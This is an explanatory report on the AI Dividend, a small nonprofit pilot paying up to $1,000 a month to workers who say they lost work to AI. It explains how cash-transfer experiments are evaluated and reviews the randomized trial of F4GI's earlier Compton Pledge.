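# The AI Dividend pilot and earlier experiments with unconditional cash

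## What cash experiments test and how they are read

An unconditional cash transfer is money that comes with no rule on how the recipient spends it and no duty to work, train or report in return. *Guaranteed Income In The Wild* (Landry, 2024) points out that the United States, by contrast, ties almost all cash aid to work and gives most other help as vouchers. Cities, charities and researchers have tested unconditional cash in recent years. *Cash Rules Everything Around Me* (University of Chicago Urban Labs, 2025), a review of the research, counts more than 150 American pilots under way or recently finished.

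Interest in unconditional cash programs grew around 2016, and Stanford Basic Income Lab's *What is Basic Income?* attributes this mainly to fear that automation would push people out of jobs. Since late March 2026, the AI Dividend, a small nonprofit program, has paid up to $1,000 a month to people who say they lost work to AI. The results of giving other people cash are the best guide to what such payments might do, but they are easy to misread.

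### Kinds of cash program

The simplest unconditional transfer is a single payment. In Vancouver, the New Leaf Project gave people experiencing homelessness a one-time payment of $7,500 to use as they liked.

A guaranteed income is a series of regular, unconditional cash payments to a chosen group, usually people below a set income level and usually for a limited time. Chelsea Eats, in Chelsea, Massachusetts, is a typical case. It gave households $200 to $400 a month, depending on their size, for nine months. A lottery picked the households, with better odds for those that reported more need.

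A universal basic income is paid to everyone individually, with no end date. The Marshall Islands began paying one in November 2025. *Marshall Islands launches first universal basic income scheme to stop outward migration* (Evans, 2026) describes quarterly payments of $200 to every citizen who registers, regardless of age, job or income. Whether $800 a year is enough to count as a universal basic income depends on the definition. University of Chicago Urban Labs reserves the term for payments that cover the basic cost of living, which this amount does not, while the Stanford Basic Income Lab sets no minimum.

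Writers on cash experiments use the terms "guaranteed income" and "universal basic income" loosely. Landry uses them interchangeably when discussing the experiments, and Corinth and Mayhew (2026) include any program of regular, unconditional cash payments in their survey of the American pilots. This matters little as long as readers remember that the American pilots paid selected people for a limited time, so none tested a permanent payment to everyone.

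Cash plus is cash combined with something else, such as training, mentoring or counseling. Roelen, Devereux and colleagues explain in *How to Make 'Cash Plus' Work* that aid agencies turned to it because cash alone often fell short on longer-term outcomes like nutrition and learning. In Lesotho, for example, a program combined cash with seeds and training, and GSDRC, a research service on international development, reports that the combination did more for household food production. If researchers only compare people who got cash and training with people who got neither, they can measure the effect of the package but can't tell which part produced it. To find out, they also need a group that received cash alone. In a Bangladesh program that included such a group, cash with lessons on health and family behavior improved nutrition and reduced violence between partners more than cash alone did.

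### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Counting how many participants have jobs a year later is an obvious but poor way to judge a program for people out of work, because many would have found jobs anyway.

Suppose a program pays 100 people who have just lost their jobs, and a year later 60 of them are working. Of 100 similar people who received nothing, 58 are working. The payments therefore led to two additional jobs, since 58 of the people paid would have found work anyway. Comparing the paid group only with its own situation before the program, when none of them worked, would wrongly credit the payments with all 60 jobs.

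Those numbers are invented, but they are close to real American figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) covers people aged 20 and over who lost or left a job because their employer closed or moved, had too little work for them, or abolished their position or shift. Between January 2023 and December 2025, this happened to 3.3 million people who had held their jobs for at least three years. By January 2026, 66.1 percent of them were working again, 18.3 percent were unemployed and 15.7 percent had left the labor force. If someone had sent them all monthly checks and then counted how many had jobs, the two thirds who were working would have looked like successes of the checks.

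J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials of social programs, says a before-and-after comparison is valid only if outcomes would have stayed the same without the program. People who have just lost work almost inevitably fail that condition, because they enter at a low point. Orr, Bell and Klerman (2011), in *Designing Reliable Impact Evaluations*, use data from the National JTPA Study, a large trial of a federal job-training program, to show how steep the recovery can be. Among applicants randomly excluded from the training, average monthly earnings were lowest in the month before they applied, then roughly doubled over the next 18 months without the program. Evaluators in the 1960s had used this kind of rise to measure the impact of earlier training programs, and so greatly overestimated it.

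Finding a comparison group after the fact has limited value. An evaluator could look for non-participants who earned equally little in recent months, but many of those people always earn little, while the participants are having an unusually bad year. The participants' earnings then climb back toward normal, the comparison group's stay flat, and the gap looks like an effect of the program. Orr and colleagues object that nobody can tell whether such a method has succeeded without running a randomized trial of the same program, though they do not claim that these methods always fail.

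### Randomized trials and their vocabulary

A randomized trial assigns people by chance to a treatment group, which gets the program, or a control group, which does not. The two groups have similar shares of people whose circumstances are improving or worsening, and both face the same labor market. The control group's outcomes therefore show what would have happened to the treatment group without the money.

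The effect is the difference in an outcome between the two groups. In the example above, it is 60 percent minus 58 percent, or two percentage points. An effect stated in percentage points can look much smaller than the same effect stated as a percentage of the starting level. Alaska's yearly dividend to its residents raised part-time employment by 1.8 percentage points, according to research by Jones and Marinescu summarized by University of Chicago Urban Labs. That is an increase of 17 percent, because only about one Alaskan in ten worked part-time to begin with.

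Random assignment makes the groups similar but not identical. One group may happen to get a few more people who were about to find jobs anyway. J-PAL's *Introduction to randomized evaluations* notes that these chance differences shrink as a study grows. A confidence interval shows how much uncertainty they leave about the effect. If researchers repeated the trial many times and computed a 95 percent interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true effect.

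With 100 people in each group, the standard formula puts the interval around the two-point effect at roughly −12 to +16 percentage points. So the trial is compatible with cash that keeps a good many people out of work, and equally with cash that gets a good many people into it. With 10,000 people in each group and the same shares working, the interval would run from about 0.6 to 3.4 points, and one could say with some confidence that the payments helped a little. (How small an effect a study can reliably find, its minimum detectable effect, matters a great deal for very small pilots.)

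Researchers usually call an effect statistically significant when the 95 percent interval excludes zero. Landry says that a study "rules out" effects outside the interval, which is useful because it prompts readers to ask what the study has not ruled out. In Baby's First Years, a trial that paid $333 a month to new mothers at or near the poverty line, the share of mothers in education or training was 3.5 percentage points higher in the treatment group. The difference was not significant, but the study could not rule out an increase of eight points, so it would be wrong to report that the money had no effect on schooling.

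Even if the cash did nothing, a study that measures a hundred outcomes will find about five "significant" effects by chance. Careful researchers therefore decide in advance which outcomes matter most and how they will analyze them, and record this in a pre-analysis plan.

#### People who never take the money

Analysts of a cash program count everyone who was offered the money, a rule called intention-to-treat. They include people who won the program's lottery but never collected, even though the money cannot have changed those people's lives.

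The running example shows how leaving out people who never take up the payments can distort the result. With everyone counted, 60 percent of the treatment group and 58 percent of the control group are working, an effect of plus two points. Suppose that 10 of the 100 people in the treatment group never take up the payments, and that nine of those 10 had found a job before the first payment and lost interest. Without them, 51 of the remaining 90 are working, or 56.7 percent, and the effect becomes minus 1.3 points, although nobody's employment has changed. The control group also contains people who found jobs quickly, but researchers can't identify and remove them in the same way, because they had no offer to decline.

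*Why intention-to-treat matters* (Ferreira and Tanni, 2026) describes a Brazilian medical trial of two kinds of breathing support in which 117 of 1,766 patients received the treatment meant for the other group. Some switched because they were getting worse. Grouping patients by the treatment they actually received would have made group membership depend on the course of the illness rather than on chance.

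Counting everyone who was offered the cash, including those who decline, measures the effect of *offering* it. Where many people decline, this effect will usually be smaller than the effect on those who accept. It is often the more useful number for someone deciding whether to fund a program, since people can decline a real program's cash too.

#### People who stop answering

Attrition, the loss of participants who stop answering surveys, does more damage to cash experiments than refusals do. Chaplin and Dwan (2024), in *Intention‐to‐treat analyses and missing outcome data*, warn that researchers disagree about whether an "intention-to-treat" analysis requires outcome data for everyone. Some use the term for an analysis that keeps people in their assigned groups but covers only those who replied, so an analysis described this way may still lack outcomes for some participants.

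How much harm attrition does depends on who leaves. If a laboratory spoils some blood samples by accident, the study only gets smaller, because the loss is unrelated to the patients' health. But people drop out of a cash experiment for reasons that may be related to the outcome, and the cash gives recipients more reason than controls to stay in touch. Suppose all 100 recipients in the example reply, but only 70 of the controls do. The true difference in employment is still two points. If 20 of the 30 missing controls are out of work and too discouraged to fill in a questionnaire, then 48 of the remaining 70 have jobs, and the cash appears to *reduce* employment by almost nine points. If 20 of the 30 are instead too busy with a new job to reply, the cash appears to raise employment by almost six points.

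Landry reviews only trials in which both groups answered surveys at roughly the same rate. This would exclude some well-known pilots, such as a basic income pilot in Denver that had lost nearly half its sample by the ten-month survey. University of Chicago Urban Labs treats that pilot's results as inconclusive. Tax or payroll records help where researchers can get them, because they include people who ignore surveys.

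#### People outside the study

A spillover is an effect of the payments on people who do not receive them. A recipient may lend money to a neighbor, or stop competing with the neighbor for a job. If the neighbor is in the control group, comparing the groups gives an inaccurate estimate of the payments' effect. Some spillovers appear only when a program is large, so a small pilot cannot detect them. Employers can easily replace a few hundred people in a city who work less, but Landry argues that they would probably have to raise wages if millions did. Alaska pays its dividend to nearly the whole state, and Jones and Marinescu suggest that the extra spending created demand for workers, which may have offset any wish to work less.

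### Why cash might change how much people work

Economists give two separate reasons to expect that cash will reduce work.

The income effect is that people with more money can afford to work less, and some will. A parent might drop a weekend shift. Someone who has just lost a job will more often take longer to find a new one, because with the rent paid there is less pressure to accept the first offer. The wait may lead to a better job or just to more time out of work, and researchers cannot tell which from the first few months of employment figures.

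The substitution effect arises when a benefit shrinks as earnings rise, so that extra work pays less. Suppose someone earns $20 an hour and loses 50 cents of benefit for every dollar earned. Ten more hours bring in $200 but reduce the benefit by $100, so the person gains $10 for each extra hour. Even a person who does not feel richer therefore has a reason to work less. A negative income tax, which researchers tested in five North American experiments between 1968 and 1975, pays the most to people with no other income and less as they earn more, so recipients face both the income effect and the substitution effect.

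Most recent American pilots pay the same amount whatever the recipient earns, so they test the income effect almost alone. Landry makes this point about the debate over the federal child tax credit. In 2021 Congress temporarily gave most parents the full credit whether or not they worked, which removed a bonus for working. The credit's main critics predicted a fairly large drop in employment, mostly from the substitution effect. Pilots with flat payments cannot settle that dispute. For the same reason, their results can't be assumed to apply to a benefit that stops when the recipient finds a job, as unemployment insurance generally does.

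Time limits also matter because people who know that the checks will end in a year have good reason to keep their jobs. A permanent payment could well have a larger effect on work than any pilot has measured.

The opposite argument is that cash helps people work, because looking for a job and commuting to one cost money. Someone whose car has broken down may be unable to reach an interview or an early-morning shift. A parent needs childcare before the first paycheck arrives. Training means fees and weeks without wages. Advocates also hope that cash will help more slowly, by improving health or letting people move to towns with more openings. If these obstacles are what keep people out of work, a few hundred dollars a month could raise employment.

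These forces can affect different people in the same trial. If five recipients in a hundred quit their jobs and five others get their cars repaired and start work, the average effect on employment is zero, the same as if the money had changed nobody's behavior.

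## The AI Dividend: who runs it, who is paid and what is asked of them

The AI Dividend sent out its first payments in late March 2026. Brian Merchant, a technology journalist, broke the news in his newsletter *Blood in the Machine*, and much of the other early coverage relies on his report. Business Insider interviewed the organizers two months later and described somewhat different terms. The differences concern what recipients must do for the money and whether they might lose it if they find a job, so they matter for predicting the program's effect on work.

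Two political proposals share the program's name. One is a congressional candidate's plan for direct payments if AI displaces American workers, described in Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth*. The other is the permanent income floor for everyone proposed in *The AI Pledge for Humanity*.

### The organizers

Two nonprofits, the AI Commons Project and the Fund for Guaranteed Income (F4GI), run the program. The AI Commons Project assesses applicants and decides who is eligible. Gizmodo's *A Program Is Now Sending Basic Income Payments to AI-Impacted Workers* describes it as a subsidiary of F4GI. F4GI had already distributed more than $25 million through earlier cash programs, according to AICV's *First AI-Specific Cash Assistance Program Launches as UBI Debate Accelerates* (2026), a short briefing for California's Coachella Valley. F4GI's executive director is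 Nick Salazar.

The other organizer, What We Will, is a new worker center, a group that helps and organizes workers outside a traditional union. It began within the Tech Workers Coalition, a grassroots labor organization, in response to the mass layoffs of 2025 and 2026. Its founder, Kaitlin Cort, is a software engineer who has taught in several job-training programs. Cort told Merchant that her students had struggled to find any work, and that the few jobs they got often consisted of repeatedly checking AI-written code.

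What We Will has political as well as charitable aims. An earlier plan with a nearly identical mission statement, published under the name Union of the Future Unemployed, describes how someone who asks for help after a layoff would join a community of people in the same position and eventually campaign for new laws. One goal of those campaigns was a basic income during retraining. The organizers are providing a small version of it themselves through the AI Dividend.

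### How people get in, and who they are

Applicants fill in a survey on the AI Commons Project's website, and the organization contacts those who qualify, according to Moneywise's *A basic income program trial is sending $1,000 each month to people*. Selection is rolling, so the team can admit people as they apply, whereas Chelsea Eats chose its households by lottery. The organizers do not appear to have published an income limit or explained how they rank applicants.

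The survey was not the only way into the pilot. Dean Grey, one of the first recipients, recalls that AI Commons approached him, and he tells the story at length in *I'm an early participant in a UBI program that helps workers displaced by AI* (2026).

At its launch, the program accepted people who had lost jobs, pay or opportunities to AI. A copywriter whose clients now pay half as much could apply, as could a graduate who has never found a first job. Neither would count as displaced in the Bureau of Labor Statistics survey, because neither has lost a job. It is also hard to show that AI caused any particular loss.

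Cort told Merchant that the program was not only for tech workers but also for others such as call center workers, copywriters, journalists, data annotators (who label the examples that AI systems learn from) and creative workers. Many of the first recipients nevertheless came from tech or were trying to enter it. Some had low incomes, some were aspiring software engineers who could not find work, and some had spent more than a year looking for a job after a layoff. Cort said this was because AI had hit software engineering especially hard and many of her own students had pressing needs. It is understandable for a small charity to begin there, but if many recipients came through the organizers' own contacts, they will not be typical even of tech workers who lost jobs to AI.

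By May the program had nearly 50 participants, according to Business Insider's *A tech worker coalition is piloting a basic income program for AI job losses* (2026). The article describes the program's purpose as retraining entry-level workers who can't find jobs and tech workers who lost theirs because of AI. Salazar said some participants were facing homelessness.

Grey's history shows how loosely "displaced by AI" can fit a recipient. He worked mostly in management jobs, then spent about four years in trucking and saved enough to attend a coding boot camp. A training company that had promised to lead him into industry work put him on a waiting list, and after about five months he got a contract position with Infosys, an IT services company. When the contract ended, he sent out hundreds of applications and got a handful of phone screenings and two video interviews. AI may well have closed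 off the career he had trained for, but he does not describe an employer replacing him with software.

### The terms in March and in May

The March terms below come from the excerpt of Merchant's report reproduced by the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN) and from Salazar's remarks to Merchant. The May terms come from Business Insider.

| | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment | $1,000 | Up to $1,000 |
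| Duration | One year | Six to 12 months |
| Recipients | 25 to 50 | Nearly 50 |
| Conditions | "No-strings" | "Conditional", because only workers displaced by AI qualify |
| Services | "Reskilling" alongside the cash | Training, mentoring and projects |

The change from "no-strings" to "conditional" is probably not a reversal. Salazar was explaining to Business Insider that the AI Dividend is not a universal basic income because only a certain group can get it. Nearly every American pilot is conditional in that sense, but cash is normally called unconditional if recipients don't have to do anything for it, however narrowly the program selects them. In May, Salazar neither withdrew nor repeated the March promise.

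The phrase "up to $1,000" is harder to interpret. It could mean that the organizers pay less to people who have smaller needs, earn more during the pilot, or take less part in the program. It could also be mere caution, since Business Insider gives the stipend as a flat $1,000 elsewhere in its article. The organizers do not appear to have explained the phrase. If the payment does shrink as earnings rise, recipients face the substitution effect, which most recent American pilots avoided.

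They also do not appear to have said whether the payments stop when a recipient finds work, though Salazar told Business Insider that the goal is for participants to find another job. The program accepted people who had only lost pay, so having some work evidently did not rule out every applicant at the start. But because the term can be anywhere from six to 12 months, the program could easily end the payments early for someone who had found a full-time job.

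A recipient with five payments left might be offered a job at $3,000 a month. If the payments continue regardless, the recipient will have $4,000 a month until the payments run out. If taking the job ends the payments, the recipient gives up $5,000 over those five months, and the job raises their income by only $2,000 a month during that time. Most people would still take the job, but some might hold out for a better one. Recipients who did not know which rule applied might also hesitate, so it would help if the organizers stated it clearly.

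### Mentoring and projects

According to Moneywise, Salazar argues for combining cash with training because building AI-related skills takes time, money and connections. The cash provides some of the time and money. To help with connections, Cort wants recipients to have mentors and a project to show employers, ideally one with real users, because she thinks video courses are not enough.

For Grey this means a meeting every morning where participants discuss what they are building and what is holding them up. He also sees mentors weekly and writes code with more experienced engineers. His main project is a chatbot meant to explain each state's unemployment rules to people who have just lost their jobs and direct them to human help. Cort told Merchant that the organizers might need to recommend careers in healthcare or the skilled trades to some recipients instead.

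It is unclear whether recipients must take part in any of this. The term "no-strings", used in March, implies that they need not, and no public account mentions a penalty for staying away. But a meeting every morning is a substantial commitment, and Grey does not say what would happen if he missed one. What We Will also describes its support as mutual aid, in which members are expected to give as well as receive, though it does not present this as a rule for people who get the AI Dividend. Even if attendance is officially voluntary, someone who depends on the monthly payment may be reluctant to miss a meeting.

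The services were also unfinished when the payments began. What We Will lists its programs as still in development and asks for volunteers and funding. Grey said in May that the curriculum was still taking shape. So someone who joined in March may have received much less training in the first months than someone who joined later, even with the same monthly payment.

This makes the AI Dividend a cash-plus program, and as usual with such programs, it is hard to separate the effects of the cash from those of the mentoring. The two could even have opposite effects. Projects and mentors might eventually help a recipient get a better job, but they also take time away from applying for work, so employment could look worse for the first few months and better afterward.

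#### The Oracle workers

The program also works with hundreds of laid-off workers, including about 270 former employees of the software company Oracle, according to Business Insider. These workers are not recipients. Paying just the former Oracle employees $1,000 each a month would cost about $270,000, which would use up nearly all of the program's starting money in the first month.

Former Oracle employees seem to have received help mostly with organizing. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that, through Cort, they formed a Slack channel that grew to hundreds of members. More than 600 people signed a letter asking Oracle for better severance and longer healthcare coverage. Oracle replied that it would only accept individual letters, and the workers who then wrote individually had no success. What We Will also plans to help laid-off workers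 claim benefits, negotiate severance and find immigration lawyers.

Many of these workers are at a different stage of their careers from the graduates and boot camp students among the recipients. What We Will and former employees surveyed 272 people Oracle had laid off and found that 62 percent were over 40 and 22 percent had worked there for more than 15 years. (The figure of about 270 may come from this survey, since the numbers are close.) Cort told Business Insider that some had spent many years on one part of an old code base and had little exposure to newer tools. If the AI Dividend later pays people from this group, the change in recipients alone could change its results.

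### The budget

One recipient costs $12,000 a year at the full rate, so the organizers' initial $300,000 can pay 25 people for a year or 50 people for six months. This matches the ranges the organizers have given, 25 to 50 recipients and six to 12 months. Paying 50 people for a full year would take $600,000. The organizers may have shortened the minimum term because they had filled nearly all their places before finding more money, but they have not publicly given that reason.

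The calculation also assumes that the whole $300,000 goes to recipients. If the organizers spent a tenth of it on running costs such as mentors and staff, instead of covering those from other funds, the rest would pay only 22 people for a year.

The organizers hoped to distribute far more: $3 million in 2026, enough to pay 250 people for a year. They would have needed 300 recipients from the start to spend it all in 2026, because there was time for only about 10 monthly payments between late March and December. Business Insider wrote in May that the program "will distribute" $3 million over one year, but the March reports call this a goal, and the organizers had a tenth of the money.

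They planned to raise the rest by pressing the major AI companies to contribute. AICV names Anthropic as one of the companies they were asking, and says no major AI company had publicly committed money by the launch on March 25. None appears to have done so since. Gizmodo notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI has supported universal basic income and funded research on it, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has called it "better than nothing." Business Insider reports that Altman no longer thinks it is a good plan.

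If 50 people had received the full amount from the beginning, the late August payment would have used up the starting money. Rolling selection probably made it last somewhat longer. A recipient who began a six-month term in March would also have received the last payment around late August. The organizers do not appear to have said publicly whether they found the money to continue, how many people they have paid since May, or how many of the first recipients have found work. Bansal's June article is about What We Will's organizing at tech companies and does not discuss the payments.

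### What the organizers plan to measure

The organizers want to collect evidence as well as provide relief. De Boer, in *Laid Off by AI?*, quotes Merchant on the organizers' hope to "gather data about the impact the funds have on workers." Cort and Salazar told Business Insider that they want to test what a safety net for widespread AI disruption could look like. De Boer adds that the organizers will follow recipients through 2027, but this may be a misreading. Merchant wrote that the *payments* would run through 2026 and into 2027, and no other account mentions such a long follow-up.

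The organizers do not appear to have named the outcomes they will measure or described a comparison group. Without a comparison group, they can report how many recipients found jobs but not how many would have found them without the payments. The application survey could still record people's circumstances before the first payment.

Rejected applicants would be a risky comparison group because the team selects recipients by need on a rolling basis. If the team picks the people in the worst trouble, the applicants it turns down are better off to begin with and will probably find work sooner, which would make the payments look harmful. If it instead picks the people most likely to benefit from mentoring, the payments will look better than they are. A lottery among eligible applicants would solve this problem with little extra work if more people qualify than the budget can cover, but the small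 number of recipients would still be a problem.

The organizers' closeness to recipients may affect the answers too. A recipient who meets the program's mentors every week, and knows that one of its organizers campaigns for stronger income support, may not want to report that the money made little difference. Payroll or tax records would avoid this problem for employment and earnings, but they don't measure stress or confidence, the benefits Grey emphasizes most.

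### Objections to the program

Philip Luck directs the economics program at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington. He argues in Business Insider that governments already struggle to balance their budgets and could hardly afford monthly payments to a large part of the population. He also finds it hard to imagine an economy that does not need most people's labor. He would rather governments expand unemployment insurance and anti-poverty programs, and use means tests to direct limited money to those who need it most.

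This is mainly an argument against a universal basic income, and much of it does not apply to the AI Dividend as Salazar describes it. The program selects people who have lost work to AI, pays them for a limited time and tries to get them into new jobs. Luck thinks assistance makes sense for people who need to learn new skills. He and the organizers also partly agree about unemployment insurance, since What We Will lists expanding it, alongside basic income pilots, among current proposals for stabilizing incomes. Their remaining difference is over means testing. Many early recipients had low incomes, but the organizers have not announced an income limit, so the program could in principle pay a laid-off engineer with large savings.

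Unemployment insurance is a stronger alternative in some states than in others. The maximum benefit is $235 a week in Mississippi and $1,104 in Massachusetts, according to Union of the Future Unemployed. The AI Dividend's $1,000 a month comes to about $231 a week, nearly the Mississippi maximum and about a fifth of the Massachusetts one. For a worker who qualifies for generous benefits, expanding the existing system might do more than a program like this. It would do less for a graduate who has never held a job, because unemployment insurance normally requires a record of recent earnings. Grey received unemployment benefits for a time but says they were not enough to build a future on.

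Critics of basic income also worry that it would leave people idle and dependent. The investor Marc Andreessen, cited by Business Insider, wrote in 2023 that it would turn people into "zoo animals." Grey says the stipend has had the opposite effect on him, because it lets him work on his résumé, his projects and his professional contacts instead of worrying about overdue bills. His account fits the argument that cash can remove obstacles to work. But he was still looking for a job when he gave it, and one recipient's experience cannot show the payments' average effect.

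In a one-line note above its excerpt from Merchant's report, BIEN warns that the AI Dividend does not meet its definition of a basic income. Salazar agrees, because the program is neither universal nor permanent. "Guaranteed income" is a better name for the payments if they really are unconditional.

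## The Compton Pledge: two years of payments to 695 households

F4GI had been running cash programs for more than five years when the AI Dividend began. Through its first and best-studied program, the Compton Pledge, it made unconditional payments to about 800 low-income households in Compton, California, from late 2020 to 2023. Economists followed 695 of them in a randomized trial. University of Chicago Urban Labs counts the trial among the three most rigorous evaluations of recent American pilots. After 18 months, recipients had lower incomes, excluding the payments, and lower spending than the control group.

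### F4GI's first program

Nika Soon-Shiong founded F4GI, which lists its launch date as August 2020 on the donation site Propeller. Two months later, Compton's mayor, Aja Brown, announced the Pledge with F4GI and the Jain Family Institute, a research group that specializes in guaranteed income. They planned to reach people with irregular or informal jobs, immigrants of varied legal status and people who had been in prison, according to Jain Family Institute's *JFI, Mayor Aja Brown, and Fund for Guaranteed Income announce...* (2020).

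Compton has about 100,000 residents. One in five was unemployed at the height of the pandemic, according to an essay by Soon-Shiong on the Basic Income Earth Network's website. A second charity held the money, while F4GI built the payment system and sent the payments. Soon-Shiong puts the program's total at $10.2 million, while the Los Angeles Sentinel's *Compton Pledge* reported $9.1 million in planned payments. Either sum is at least 30 times what the AI Dividend started with.

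### How the trial worked

*The Design and Impact of Cash Transfers* (Balakrishnan, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is the most recent account of the trial, and its main figures match those in an earlier version, *Household Responses to Guaranteed Income* (Balakrishnan, Chan and colleagues, 2024). Balakrishnan works at the Jain Family Institute, which helped launch the Pledge, so the team was not entirely independent of the program, though the main findings are not flattering to it.

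In February and March 2021 the researchers invited people in Compton to join a study of well-being, without mentioning cash. They found these people through voter rolls, the public housing list, community groups and random phone calls. A household qualified if it included someone aged 23 to 57, had an income below 220 percent of the federal poverty line and received no federal disability benefits, which the payments might have reduced. A lottery then put 695 households in the treatment group and 1,402 in the control group. The trial excludes about 100 other households that had started receiving money before the design was final.

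The participants were 35 years old on average, and about three quarters of them were women. The average household had more than four members, and more than half of the recipient households were below the poverty line.

F4GI paid $300 a month to households without children, $450 to those with one child and $600 to those with two or more, whatever they earned. Half of the recipients got their money on the 7th and 21st of each month, and the other half got the same total in one payment near the start of each quarter. Everyone knew in advance that the payments would stop after two years. State and local agencies agreed not to count the payments when calculating food aid, cash welfare and housing vouchers. Because the payments did not depend on earnings or reduce those benefits, the experiment measured almost only the income effect.

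Seventy of the 695 households never collected their payments, mostly because F4GI could not reach them by phone or email. The researchers still count them in the treatment group because they use an intention-to-treat analysis. The average payment among households that answered the main survey, including those that never collected, was $450 a month.

That survey ran from May to September 2022, about 18 months after the payments began. Participants got $50 for completing it, but only 1,074 of the 2,097 households (51 percent) did. The rate was 54 percent in the treatment group and 50 percent in the control group. These similar rates are reassuring, and the researchers found no sign that different kinds of households had dropped out of the two groups. But they could check only what they had recorded at the start, such as income, age and ethnicity.

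Half the households did not reply to the survey, so even a modest difference between recipients and non-recipients in that half would change the result. Among those who replied, the share of people working was five percentage points lower for recipients. The true effect would be zero if the share was five points higher for recipients in the half that did not reply, and a fall of 10 points if it was 15 points lower. Official records could have reduced this uncertainty, but too few participants agreed to let the researchers use them.

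### Incomes rose in both groups, but less among recipients

Excluding the payments, monthly household income was $333 (10 percent) lower in the treatment group than in the control group, with a 95 percent interval of roughly $90 to $575. Incomes rose in both groups after early 2021, as vaccines arrived and businesses reopened, so the gap does not mean that recipients' incomes fell.

| | Control group | Treatment group |
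|---|---|---|
| Monthly household income, January 2021 | $2,566 | $2,390 |
| Monthly household income, mid-2022 | $3,341 | $2,848 |
| Increase | $775 | $458 |
| Respondents working, January 2021 | 58% | 61% |
| Respondents working, mid-2022 | 74% | 67% |

*Income excludes the Pledge payments.*

Recipients' incomes rose $317 less than the control group's. The estimate is $333 after the researchers adjust for small differences between the groups, such as in household size and starting income.

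With the payments included, recipients had only $92 a month more than controls, a difference that could be due to chance. So about four fifths of the average payment replaced other income. (Subtracting $333 from $450 gives $117 rather than $92 because the researchers' weights and adjustments affect the two estimates differently.)

It is hard to know whether the same thing would happen outside a pandemic. Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest that some recipients may have used the money to keep their distance from other people. Both groups also received stimulus checks and other federal help, which may have reduced the Pledge's effect. Someone who waits a few months to take a job quickly falls behind everyone else in a fast recovery, but might not fall far behind in a flat job market. The OpenResearch trial in Texas and Illinois also found lower income and employment, but it took place at about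 the same time, so it doesn't show whether the result would hold under other conditions.

### Hours did not change on average

Respondents in both groups worked about 26 hours a week on average, counting those without jobs as zero. The estimated effect of the payments was an increase of 0.03 hours, with an interval of about three hours in either direction. The five-point gap in the share of people working was not statistically significant either, though the trial could not rule out a fall of about 10 points. Employed recipients reported working about two hours a week more than employed controls, which could explain how average hours stayed level while fewer recipients worked, but this difference could also be due to chance.

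The question about hours covered only the person who filled in the survey, while the income figure covers the whole household. This partly explains how income could be lower without a change in hours. Of the $333 gap, $162 came from the respondent's own earnings, $130 from other household members' income and $39 from public benefits. None of these three differences is significant by itself. The researchers also infer that some recipients moved to lower-paying jobs, but they have no direct evidence of this.

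### People with little or no work, and single mothers

The payments seem to have affected employment most among people who had worked fewer than 20 hours a week in January 2021. By mid-2022, 42 percent of the recipients in this group were working, compared with 54 percent of the controls. After adjustment, the payments reduced employment in this group by 13 percentage points, with an interval from about 1 to 25 points. Among people who had worked 20 hours or more, the effect was two points and not significant.

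Balakrishnan and colleagues call the people who worked under 20 hours part-time workers, but most of them had no job. About 640 of the 1,074 respondents were working in January 2021, and 576 of those worked at least 20 hours, so only about 60 of the 498 people in the part-time group had any work. The result is mainly about people who were out of work when the payments began, who are the Compton participants most similar to the AI Dividend's recipients. The cash reduced the share of them who had a job 18 months later. A single survey can't show whether they caught up afterward or whether the jobs they eventually took were better.

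Among the 240 single mothers in the survey, by contrast, the treatment group averaged 6.4 more hours of work a week than the control group, although the confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 13 hours. The payments did not change the share who worked. Among single mothers with jobs, the gap was 9.6 hours, which is statistically significant. But this comparison leaves out everyone without a job, and the cash may have affected who had one, so random assignment protects it less well from bias.

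The researchers think this is because single mothers have to work, while women in other households are freer to spend time with their families. That would explain why single mothers did not cut back, but not why they worked more. Perhaps the money paid for childcare or a car repair that let them work longer hours, but the survey did not test this. Oddly, single mothers who received the money reported worse food security than those who did not, despite working more.

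Both results are tentative because the researchers looked at many subgroups. Their pre-analysis plan listed four ways of dividing the sample (by sex, income, race and receipt of the federal child tax credit), but not by earlier working hours or single motherhood. The lower income and lower spending in the full sample held up after a correction for testing several outcomes, but the researchers made no such correction across subgroups. A rough calculation from their figures also suggests that chance could explain the difference between the 13-point effect and the two-point effect. I would not dismiss the finding about people out of work, since the income effect predicts it, but other trials still need to test it.

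### How recipients could have both less income and less spending

Recipients spent $302 a month less than controls, or about 10 percent, excluding cars and other major durable goods. They spent less on housing, utilities, phone bills, transport and the care of children and elderly relatives. Lower transport and care costs would fit with less work outside the home. Because the researchers did not ask about spending at the start, they cannot say whether recipients cut their spending or just raised it less than controls did.

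People who have slightly more money coming in and spend less must be saving, repaying debt or buying things that the spending figure leaves out. Balakrishnan and colleagues check whether recipients' debts and assets account for the difference. Recipients had $92 a month more than controls, payments included, and spent $302 less, a combined difference of $394 a month. If that held for all 18 months, it would total $7,092. Recipients' non-mortgage debts were $2,190 lower than controls' debts, or 31 percent of that total. Their net assets (savings and possessions minus debts, excluding homes) were $2,498 higher, or 35 percent. The two percentages can't be added because the net figure already includes the lower debt.

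The researchers conclude that the implied savings are enough to account for the gain in net assets, but about $4,600 of the $7,092 remains unaccounted for. Neither the debt figure nor the asset figure is statistically significant. The researchers acknowledge that the results for households paid quarterly are especially puzzling, because these households spent $383 a month less than controls but had no more net assets. In a shorter follow-up survey in 2023, recipients were no more likely than controls to say they had tried to pay down debt, with about half of each group saying so.

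Measurement could be part of the problem. The researchers counted missing answers about spending as zero, so recipients would seem to spend less if they skipped more of the questions. The Jain Family Institute said in its press release, *Household Responses to Guaranteed Income*, that the evidence indicated households had used the money to pay down debt. That is a reasonable guess, but the trial did not establish it.

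### Less fear of eviction, but no clear change in stress

The clearest benefit was in housing security, which rose by 0.29 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the control group to about the 61st percentile. Nearly all of the improvement came from one question about how likely respondents thought eviction was. Recipients were just as likely as controls to be behind on their rent or mortgage, at around one household in five. Perhaps knowing that another payment was coming made people feel safer even when they owed money.

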